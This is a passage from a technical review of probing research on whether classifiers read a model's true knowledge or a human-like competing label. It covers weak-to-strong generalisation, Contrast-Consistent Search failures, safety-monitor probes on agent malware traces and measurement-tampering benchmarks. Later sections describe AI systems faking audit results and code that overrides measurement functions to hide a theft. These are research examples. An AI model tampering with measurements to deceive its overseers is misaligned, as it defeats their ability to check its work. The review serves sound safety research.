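At b = 0 the activations contain no trace of the supervisor's mistakes, so the mistakes act as noise and average out. At b = 3 the probe copies nearly all of them. At b = 2 the probe is more accurate than its supervisor and recovers about a third of the gap, but it still repeats three-quarters of the supervisor's mistakes. This is the case to watch for in published results, because a positive PGR does not rule out a probe that mostly follows the supervisor's label where that label is wrong.

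Burns and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real activations from science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first k entries of the activation vector, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could match the supervisor's predictions exactly by giving the extra entries zero weight. In the experiment, the student barely improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.

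They then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped some of them at random, keeping the error rate the same. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 entries. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor before the flips, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

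Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur (2024) explain this with geometry in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Take the simplest case, in which the student fits a linear function of its activations to the supervisor's scores by least squares, with unlimited data, and the truth is also such a function. The student is then the closest point to the supervisor within a flat space that contains the truth. The three points form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras

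supervisor's error = student's error + student's misfit to the supervisor

where each term is a mean squared difference. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student fails to fit the supervisor by 0.05, the student's own error is 0.15. A student that can reproduce its supervisor perfectly gains nothing.

The equation assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out a gain for a typical probe, which has thousands of weights and can often fit every training label exactly. With limited data, a probe can fit all its wrong labels and still be right about new examples. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) works out when this happens for a linear classifier that picks the shortest weight vector that fits every label.

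In their model, the supervisor learns from n correct labels and then labels m = nᵘ new examples for the student. The student's activations have nᵖ entries. They vary strongly along nʳ "favoured" directions, which together account for a fraction n⁻ᑫ of the total variance, and weakly along all the others. Truth lies along a favoured direction. The supervisor has access to some of the same features, but in a form that makes truth less prominent, with its own exponents p′, q′ and r′. Under some further conditions on the exponents, the student's accuracy approaches 100% as n grows if

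u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and it approaches 50% if u is below this threshold.

If the student has p = 2, q = 1.1 and r = 0.2, and the supervisor has p′ = 1.8, q′ = 1.4 and r′ = 0.1, the threshold is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. At n = 1,000, this threshold corresponds to roughly 2,000 weak labels. The truth direction then has a variance of about 126 in the student's activations and about 8 in the supervisor's, compared with about 1 for an ordinary direction. These numbers only illustrate the scaling, because the theorem concerns the limit of large n and ignores constant factors.

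With these exponents, the supervisor's own accuracy approaches 50% as n grows. Its labels look more and more like coin flips, and the student could imitate them perfectly, yet the student approaches 100%. The accuracy formula in the proof helps to explain how:

accuracy = ½ + arctan(λ)/π

Here λ is the strength of the truth signal in the student's scores relative to everything else in them. The formula gives 75% for λ = 1 and about 97% for λ = 10. Each weak label carries very little information about truth, but the student's features amplify that information, and it adds up over many labels. The supervisor's errors add up to much less because they are spread over many directions that hardly vary in the student's activations.

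Wu and Sahai mention linear probes on intermediate activations as one application of their results, though a given probe may not meet their assumptions. They expect, but have not proved, that a student will learn to imitate its supervisor if the supervisor's errors lie along a direction of intermediate variance and there are enough weak labels. They also expect imitation once the labels greatly outnumber the entries. If truth does not line up with a high-variance direction, the student's accuracy should fall between chance and perfection. The theorem is therefore consistent with the table above. A probe can overcome supervisor errors that are faint in its activations, but may not overcome prominent ones.

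### Training on easy examples alone

A developer might avoid wrong labels by training only on questions that people can answer with confidence. The probe or model must then answer harder questions that it was not trained on, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. But the training data still does not distinguish between the correct answer and the answer a person would give.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on only easy examples. For chess puzzles, they used difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each puzzle. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cut-off of 800 to 1,300 improved on puzzles somewhat above the cut-off, but on those rated 2,000 or more they did no better than models with no such training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, though adding harder ones generally helped.

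Part of the difference may come from how "easy" is defined. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right. They also had GPT-4 rank the questions by difficulty and trained models on the easier ones with correct labels. Generalisation then improved more steeply with model size than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, even though the extra context may make them easier for a small model. Models can therefore do well on a test like this because the questions labelled hard were not very hard.

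A classifier can also fail on hard questions without having learned the wrong thing. If a model can't solve a difficult chess puzzle, its activations don't contain the right answer for the classifier to find. A test for the human simulator needs questions with a definite wrong answer that a person would give and a right answer that the model represents internally.

### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

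The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues meet this requirement. They answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob that follow simple rules. In Bob's addition problems, the first digit of the answer is one higher than in the true sum, so 3 + 29 = 42 counts as true and 3 + 29 = 32 as false. For product reviews, the model calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. For books, it accepts any author whose first name is right.

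The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. Hard arithmetic questions use larger numbers, and hard book questions are about titles with few reader ratings. The training labels are all correct, but they also match the answers the model is about to give, so a probe that learned to predict the model's answer would reproduce Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues also report a share of the gap recovered. Their floor is the performance of the model's own answers on Bob's prompts, and their ceiling is the performance of its answers on Alice's. Because the floor comes from a model trained to be wrong, these shares are not comparable with the PGRs above from Burns and colleagues. In the latest version of the paper, which covers 12 datasets, the best method recovered 75% of the gap on Bob's hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones. Without the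 change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. The first version of the paper, which used only addition, had a different winner.

| Method | First version: AUROC, Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Latest version: share of gap, Alice to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.81 | 76% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 89% |
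| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 81% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 0.71 | 66% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | not tested | 85% |

The columns measure different things, so only the order of the methods can be compared between them. Much of the change in order seems to come from the new datasets. In the latest version, the difference of averages still beats ordinary logistic regression on addition (92% to 76%), but it loses on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (79% to 97%). A developer who had read only the first version would have had good evidence from 24 models for the difference of averages, and might have chosen the worse method for most other tasks.

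The share of the gap recovered can be misleading for single datasets. The difference of averages recovered −123% of the gap for questions about capital cities and 204% for book authors. In such cases the model does nearly as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's, so the gap is tiny and dividing by it magnifies small errors. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs before computing the overall shares.

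The results depended heavily on the layer. In the first version, supervised probes on middle layers reliably followed the correct answer on Bob's prompts. On later layers they often followed the model's output instead, and some that did well on Alice's easy questions had AUROCs well below 0.5 on Bob's hard ones. Jayabahu's ally-only probes showed the same switch between early and late layers. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer uses only performance on data like the training data, so a developer could apply it without labels from Bob's prompts. However, the switch is not guaranteed to happen in later layers.

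Contrast-Consistent Search almost never reproduced Bob's mistakes at any layer. It needs no labels, so its training data can include Bob's hard questions. In the first version, however, training it on all of Alice's and Bob's questions, at every level of difficulty, gave an AUROC of only 0.53 on Bob's hard ones, compared with 0.71 after training on Alice's easy ones alone. Prompt wording also mattered. With 13 different templates, which are closer to the varied wording expected in deployment, the average AUROC over all methods was 0.61, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for two fixed templates. The models answered about equally well in each case.

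### Sixty-nine shifts for reward models

In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), Joshua Clymer and colleagues built a broader testbed of 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. They used it to test whether a reward model trained where human feedback is reliable still rewards following instructions where feedback is unreliable. By default, the reward models favoured replies that resembled ordinary internet text, rather than learning to judge whether a reply followed the instruction. Resemblance to internet text is a competing label that pre-training would make salient.

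Methods that classify from a model's internal representations generalised better than standard fine-tuning, though they also often failed to distinguish following instructions from behaviour that resembled it in the training data. Burns and colleagues found instead that fine-tuning was more accurate than probing. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning gives a classifier more freedom to fit its training labels, which helps on similar data but can hurt when the labels no longer match what the developer wanted.

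### Whether the mistakes are realistic

A small model's mistakes may be a poor substitute for human ones. Small models fail mostly because they lack ability, and training gives a larger model no particular reason to learn the resulting errors. Human misconceptions are systematic, and a language model learns to predict them in detail because its training text is full of them. In the two-feature example, b would be small for a small model's errors and large for a person's.

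Burns and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested an extreme version of it. They added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's answer, which made the labels trivial to copy without changing their accuracy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Another test kept the error rate fixed and varied which labels were wrong. Students learned the errors quickly when the longest prompts were mislabelled, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a student will generalise from its labels.

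The added sentence may overstate the problem, because it puts the supervisor's answer into the input word for word, whereas a model would have to work out what a person would say about a new question. Even in this setting, the confidence loss produced some improvement on several tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest making the supervisor more realistic by having schoolchildren label questions for a strong model. But until someone measures how salient human errors are in a model's activations, a high PGR with a small model as supervisor is poor evidence of what would happen with a human supervisor.

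A different objection applies to the quirky models, whose mistakes depend on a name in the prompt. Fine-tuning added these mistakes with a deliberately small change to the weights, and the model still had to answer correctly for Alice, so it's not surprising that the correct answer remained readable from its activations. A model that had learned from human approval might instead say what people believe on both easy and hard questions. To train a probe, there would then be no prompts that reliably elicit the truth, only easy questions on which people's beliefs happen to be right.

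Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a model whose method of answering never tracks the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions that people can't check. They also doubt that a model keeps every character's beliefs readable in every context. Their models had only two characters to keep track of, and a language model would hardly have room for the beliefs of everyone it can imitate.

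One strength of the design is that the probe's training data contain no prompts with Bob's name, so the probe can't learn to treat them differently. It still usually finds the correct answer to those prompts at the middle layers. This is evidence that a model can work out the right answer before giving a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about models that give wrong answers out of habit, because a model that doesn't need the right answer to produce its output may never compute it.

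Mallen and colleagues propose training models on naturally flawed supervision, where nothing obvious in the prompt shows which labels are unreliable, and then using probes to catch the errors the model has learned to reproduce. Measurement tampering is a special case where the misleading labels come from sensors. For human errors, the experiment would need a ceiling probe to check that the model still represents the correct answer, and enough hard questions with known answers that people reliably get wrong.

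## Tests with a feature more prominent than truth

A developer who has no reliable labels could also try to train a probe without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak supervisor. The method then needs another way to distinguish truth from everything else in the activations. Contrast-Consistent Search, a prominent example, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

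### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns and colleagues' method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" copy's activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" copy's, so that the main remaining difference within a contrast pair should be which copy is true. It then trains a probe to minimise the sum of two penalties, one for inconsistency and one for low confidence.

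Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" copy a probability of 0.9 and the "No" copy 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss for this pair is 0.05. Giving both copies 0.5 makes the consistency term zero but the loss 0.25, and giving both 0.9 makes the loss 1.45. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. To answer a question, the probe averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so "Yes" gets a probability of 0.85.

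They hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. For instance, either both copies of a question mention a cat or neither does, so a probe that detected cats would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. To have a low loss, a probe must detect a feature that reverses when the answer does, and the method works if truth is the most prominent such feature.

In the first tests, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two copies, it reached 70.1%, which they took as evidence that truth is salient. The result also suggests that the consistency and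 confidence terms contributed little, and that both methods succeeded because truth was the main thing that varied between the copies in those datasets.

### A character's opinion and a random word

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Both terms of the loss are zero if the probe gives the "Yes" copy a probability of 1 and the "No" copy 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof does not show that a linear probe can do this, which would require the activations to encode the combination of the property and the appended answer.

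The researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews in contrast pairs ending in "positive" and "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both copies. The unsupervised methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the 50 Contrast-Consistent Search probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, also did so, with 100% accuracy.

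A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word in "Alice thinks it is positive" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion itself. Like truth, this match reverses when the answer is reversed.

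In another experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from examples in the prompt. In these, she classified the topics of texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes gave the answer Alice would give, while PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct one.

Not every model or dataset produced these failures. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the probes clearly followed Alice's opinion only when it was repeated several times. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic-classification data, the correct answer was still the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and clustering found it. These exceptions fit the explanation that unsupervised methods find whichever suitable feature is most prominent.

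Logistic regression with correct labels scored well in all these experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues tested it on its own training examples. A probe with thousands of weights can score highly on those without learning anything general, so these results are weaker evidence for supervised probes than they first appear.

A better unsupervised method might require consistency under more than negation. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a language model benefits from representing the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth. Collin Burns had argued that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. They therefore disagree partly about how many such features a model has, which these experiments did not measure.

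### Canavan and colleagues' comparison of methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods under three conditions that they expect in practice: a feature more salient than truth, a training set with very few examples of one class, and some questions with no answer the model could know. They assumed that a developer has unlabelled examples of the real task and labelled examples of a much easier one.

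| Method | How it works | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the model directly | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Shows the model examples that it labelled itself over several rounds | None |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Trains a probe for consistency and confidence | None |
| PCA | Uses the direction of greatest variation between paired copies | None |
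| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on statements that one number is larger than another | Easy task |
| Combined probe | Adds the unsupervised loss on the real task to a supervised loss on the number comparisons | Easy task |
| Ensembles | Add up the scores of many random probes or PCA directions | None or easy task |
| Ceilings | Train a probe, or prompt the model, with correct labels | Real task |

They also included random probes and prompts with random labels as baselines. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of the method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which needs more compute. That method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper reports results that match or exceed human supervision on some tasks, which leaves open whether such results would hold on less favourable data.

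### Mathematics, politics and offensive comments

For the first condition, Canavan and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B contained one correct and one incorrect solution and a claim that the first was better. To test for sycophancy, they added a sentence in which the user says a professor gave one of the two solutions' answers, chosen at random. In other versions, one solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

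Adding the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation and within 2 points with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three. They infer this from the drops in accuracy, so the result illustrates the explanation but does not test it independently.

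The professor is right about half the time, so accuracy can fall much more on the conflict examples, where the professor is wrong, than it does overall. A method whose overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70% might now score 95% on the problems the professor gets right and only 45% on those the professor gets wrong.

The researchers then tested features that occur naturally in text. They used LIAR, a set of political statements that fact-checkers have rated for accuracy. Each statement also has a label for political leaning, which is uncorrelated with accuracy in these data. Every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about leaning, as they should. This was still true of every method except the PCA ensembles when the prompt was about accuracy.

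They found a similar problem with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' predictions matched its toxicity label about as well as its explicitness label, or better. On this test, only bootstrapped prompting avoided the problem, and the PCA ensembles failed. A developer without labels would not know which of these two methods to trust on a new task.

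### Unbalanced training data

Most of the actions that a safety monitor reads are harmless, so a training set may contain few or no harmful ones. This is a problem for Contrast-Consistent Search because of the step that subtracts averages. Suppose that one entry of the activation for the "True" copy is +1 when a claim is correct and −1 when it is incorrect. If a fraction π of the claims are correct, the variance of that entry is

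4π(1 − π)

The variance of the truth entry is 1 when half the claims are correct but about 0.04 when 99% are. Subtracting the mean puts the correct claims at 0.02 and the rare incorrect ones at −1.98. Almost all the training examples are therefore close together along the truth direction, and a feature that was much less prominent in balanced data can become the most prominent one. If every claim is correct, the truth entry does not vary.

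The results on GSM8K only partly fit this argument. Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. But when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better. One possible reason, which Canavan and colleagues did not test, is that the model's confidence varies more among incorrect solutions, because some are obviously wrong and others are nearly right. Subtracting the average would not remove that variation.

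A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands from the Ctrl-Z dataset. In each sequence, an AI agent carries out an ordinary task, and in some it also downloads and runs a dummy malware file. The probes were trained on sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and then had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those sequences. This probe reached 0.87 in Llama-3.1-70B, which is surprisingly good transfer from statements such as "x is larger than y" to malware detection. In the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, although Contrast-Consistent Search could reach 0.75 there with balanced data.

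Even the balanced results were poor. In the accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length.

The dataset also contains a shortcut. Because of how the original researchers collected the data, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would rank 58% of the safe sequences as safer than every malicious one and tie on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, so a score somewhat above 0.75 would not prove that a method had detected malice. The shortcut is less likely to explain the easy-to-hard probe's 0.87, since that probe's training data contain no commands.

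### Questions without an answer

For the third condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims that are matters of value, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

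relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics, P the set for politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose the mathematics scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores have the same average and a variance of 0.25, the relative confidence is about 94%. If the political scores vary just as much as the mathematics scores, it is 50%. If their averages are also 4 apart, it falls to 25%, because much of the variation then comes from the difference between the two subjects.

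Some methods had AUROCs above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. In one example, Contrast-Consistent Search had mainly learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but treated the political claims as questions of fact and classified all the liberal answers as correct.

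Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial and that the large difference between the two subjects caused some of the failures. In practice, an unanswerable question might look much like the answerable ones around it. A probe would then find it harder to separate the two groups by subject, but a method could still be overconfident, as bootstrapped prompting was.

### Ensembles and combined training

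Unsupervised methods may find several salient features, including truth, and labels from an easy task may help identify which one is truth. Canavan and colleagues therefore built ensembles from 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. One version weights each member by whether it agrees with the rest of the ensemble. The other weights each member by its AUROC on the number comparisons, with a formula that gives a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one at chance. The combined probe instead uses the easy labels by adding the two training losses together.

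The gains were inconsistent. PCA ensembles avoided the political-leaning feature in LIAR but not the toxicity feature in the news comments. Rescaling the ensemble members to contribute equally worsened performance on the problems with a professor's answer. Another proposed remedy, which clusters the activations and normalises each cluster separately, did not help appreciably on those problems. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method was reliable under the three conditions.

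The easy labels come from number comparisons that never mention a professor, so they give no evidence for or against a direction that tracks a professor's opinion. The combined probe's unsupervised loss can still reward that direction on the real task.

The comparison left out methods that fine-tune the model, weak-to-strong methods such as the confidence loss, and any model that deliberately interferes with the probe. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a rough classifier to rebalance the training data, but they did not test this and expect the other two problems to affect the classifier too. Their main concern is that such failures would go unnoticed. A developer might validate an unsupervised method on GSM8K and then use it to find illegal actions that people can't recognise. Without labels for those actions, the developer couldn't tell that the method had stopped working.

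### Choosing the sign

Neither Contrast-Consistent Search nor PCA determines the sign of a probe, meaning which of its two groups of statements is the true one. Burns and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, reported the better of the two accuracies on the test data. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign with the higher AUROC. Both choices use correct labels that a real user would not have.

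Under this rule, an unsupervised probe cannot score below chance. A reported AUROC of 0.75 would be 0.25 for a user who picked the wrong sign. The rule also favours unsupervised probes over the easy-to-hard probe, whose sign comes from its training labels, so the smaller model's scores of 0.75 for Contrast-Consistent Search and 0.67 for the easy-to-hard probe are not strictly comparable. Canavan and colleagues also used labels, to a lesser extent, when they chose the layer by how well Contrast-Consistent Search did on the unmodified mathematics problems.

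Choosing a sign requires only one bit, and Burns and colleagues describe a way to get it without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so whichever group the probe puts the "and" statement in must be the false group. This works only if the probe classifies compound statements correctly, and Burns and colleagues did not use the method in their evaluations. It also can't distinguish truth from what a person believes, because a consistent person's beliefs follow the same rules for "and" and "or".

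Choosing the sign with a few labelled easy questions would be more practical, but that sign may be wrong for the hard questions. Jayabahu's ally-only probes, for example, ranked rival trials in almost exactly the wrong order.

### Implications for supervised probes

Labels rule out some competing features. Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's opinions at random, so about half of the reviews were conflict examples, and a supervised probe that followed her opinion would have been wrong on all of them. If Alice had been right about every labelled review, the labels would not have distinguished her opinion from the sentiment, and the probe would have given her opinion more weight the more salient it was, as in the two-feature example. The success of supervised probes in these experiments therefore depends on the opinions varying independently of the labels. A developer can't count on that if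 the people who write the labels share the opinion.

The easy-to-hard probe is closer to what a developer could train. It learns from correctly labelled number comparisons, which don't involve political leaning. Yet on LIAR, its predictions matched political leaning better than they matched the statements' accuracy. The direction it learned may also respond to politics. Alternatively, the model's own judgement of what is true may depend on political leaning, in which case even a probe that read this judgement perfectly would show the same bias. The model's direct answers were biased in the same way, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, retraining the probe would help little unless the activations also contained a more accurate judgement. A ceiling probe trained on correctly labelled political statements could reveal whether they do.

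## Tests with measurements that can be tampered with

A developer who can't judge an outcome directly may still be able to measure it in several ways. For example, an auditor can check a bank balance on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transaction records. If someone falsifies only some of these measurements, the results will differ, which is a sign that something is wrong. A probe trained on a single supervisor's labels has no such differences to learn from.

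In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test whether classifiers can use several measurements. They define measurement tampering as an AI system purposefully interfering with several measurements at once to make a bad result look good. The definition covers only measurements robust enough that they would not all be wrong by chance.

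### Real and fake positives

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a correct label for whether the outcome occurred. The examples form two sets, and in the trusted set every measurement matches the correct label. The trusted examples represent situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. A developer might have such data after training a system to imitate human demonstrations. If the developer then used reinforcement learning to improve results, the system's actions could become hard to follow.

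The untrusted set represents these harder situations. When the outcome occurs, the measurements are almost always all positive, and Roger and colleagues call such a case a real positive. In a fake positive, all the measurements are positive but the outcome does not occur. A detector can be trained on the texts and measurements in both sets, but not on labels showing which untrusted positives are fake.

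In the trusted set, "the outcome occurred" and "every measurement is positive" give each example the same label, so a probe trained there could learn either one, as could a probe trained on Jayabahu's ally trials. The two labels differ on the fake positives, which are therefore the conflict examples. Roger and colleagues score each detector by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. They ignore cases where the outcome occurred but the measurements look bad, because training a system to produce good measurements does little to encourage such cases.

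This AUROC is more lenient than one computed on conflict examples alone. Every measurement is positive in both groups, so a probe that tracks only the measurements scores 0.5 instead of 0. In the two-feature example, let c now stand for whether all the measurements are positive. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, a probe trained on ambiguous data had an AUROC of 0.16 on conflict examples. The same probe's AUROC for real against fake positives is

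Φ(√2·a²/√(a² + b²)) ≈ 0.78

The probe still gives more weight to the measurements than to the truth, but of these, only the truth differs between real and fake positives. A result well below 0.5 therefore requires some feature other than the measurements that differs between the two groups.

### A diamond in Python

One dataset represents the imaginary vault of Christiano, Cotra and Xu in short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then three measurements are taken: whether the greatest shine of any object in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The outcome of interest is whether the diamond is still in the list.

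In simplified form, a real positive might look like this:

```
vault = [Diamond()]
vault.append(ShinyGlass())              # protector
stolen = vault.pop()                    # robber

max_shine(vault) == 5                   # True
max_hardness(vault) == 5                # True
"Diamond" in str(vault)                 # True
```

The protector adds a piece of glass to the end of the list, and the robber removes the last item, which is the glass. The diamond is safe and the measurements are correct. In the next program they are also all positive, but the diamond is gone:

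```
vault = [Diamond()]
max_shine = lambda _: 5                 # protector
vault.insert(0, HardRock())             # protector
str = lambda _: "[Diamond()]"           # protector
stolen = vault.pop()                    # robber

max_shine(vault) == 5                   # True
max_hardness(vault) == 5                # True
"Diamond" in str(vault)                 # True
```

Here the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond in front of the diamond, so the robber takes the diamond and leaves the rock. The protector has also replaced the function that measures shine with one that always returns 5, and the function that prints the contents with one that always mentions a diamond. Without the second replacement, the printed contents would show only a rock, so that measurement would be negative while the other two stayed positive.

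Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates, which can produce thousands of different actions. The easy ones never make a measurement positive when the diamond is missing. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs use both kinds. Each program has one to four protector actions and three to five robber actions. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard actions.

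The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, half positive and half negative, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements and 15% have measurements that disagree. Fake positives make up 40% of the validation set, which makes the results more precise.

The validation set leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A probe that detects tampering and a probe that detects a missing diamond would therefore rank the validation examples in the same way, so the results don't show which property a successful probe has found. Roger and colleagues accept this ambiguity because either probe could be used to discourage tampering.

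### Stories, edited texts and programs

The other datasets are less tidy. In the generated stories, GPT-4 describes an AI system that must earn a certain profit, and the system's plan. Some plans aim to earn the money, and others aim to fool the company's auditor, for instance with a fake copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 also supplies the three measurements by predicting what the auditor would find on the website, by telephone and in the transaction records. The correct label is GPT-4's answer to whether the account would really contain enough money.

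The untrusted stories are deliberately confusing. Some of the systems earn their profit by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. In some stories, outsiders try to make a successful system look unsuccessful. The trusted stories are much simpler and use plain English. Of the 3,825 training examples, 11% are trusted and 13% are fake positives.

The text-properties dataset is the most artificial. Each example contains a text and a list of conditional edits, such as adding anger if the language is complex. The outcome is that the text meets the last condition on the list, which triggers three edits: expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements check whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. In a fake positive, other conditions trigger similar edits. Only 2% of the 5,313 training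 examples are fake positives.

In the function-correctness dataset, the outcome is whether a program does what its description asks, and the measurements are the results of five to ten test cases. A program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Such a case fits the definition of tampering poorly, because nobody has interfered with the tests. The trusted set consists of functions of up to four lines, excluding incorrect ones that pass some tests.

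For each dataset, Roger and colleagues used the smallest language model that could predict the measurements reasonably well. These models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Their AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements were positive was 0.93 on the diamond programs, 0.91 on the stories, 0.75 on the text properties and 0.80 on function correctness.

### Probes on a model that predicts measurements

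For all the probing techniques, the researchers first fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements in both sets. They then freeze this model and train a linear probe on its activations. They hope that predicting the measurements requires the model to infer what really happened.

| Technique | Examples used | What it learns to predict | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning (baseline) | Trusted | Whether all measurements are positive | Whole model |
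| Measurement prediction (baseline) | Both sets | Each measurement, and whether all are positive | Whole model |
| Trusted-set probe | Trusted | Whether all measurements are positive | Linear probe |
| Evidence-of-tampering probe | Trusted, and untrusted examples whose measurements disagree | Whether the measurements agree | Linear probe |
| Dirtiness probe | Positive examples from both sets | Whether an example is trusted | Linear probe |
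| Probing after concept erasure | Trusted, after removing one direction | Whether all measurements are positive | Linear probe |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Both sets | As in measurement prediction, with some labels left out | Whole model |
| Ceilings | Examples with correct labels | Whether the outcome occurred | Linear probe or whole model |

The probes read the activations at the position where the model predicts whether all the measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues considered this the most likely place to find information about the truth, but training makes the model represent the competing label there too.

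The evidence-of-tampering probe is trained to distinguish trusted examples, which have no tampering, from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, where tampering has probably partly succeeded. The diamond dataset has 5,000 examples of the first kind and 3,000 of the second. Untrusted examples whose measurements agree are left out of training because some are fake positives and would be mislabelled. The technique works if successful tampering produces similar activations to failed tampering.

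The dirtiness probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones. Its labels don't mark which untrusted positives are fake, so it can separate real from fake positives only if the fake ones happen to look less like the trusted examples than the real ones do.

Probing after concept erasure removes the direction most closely associated with the measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted set. The direction is the difference between the average untrusted activation when all measurements are positive and the average when at least one is negative. The method removes this direction in the same way as Ying and colleagues' removal procedure.

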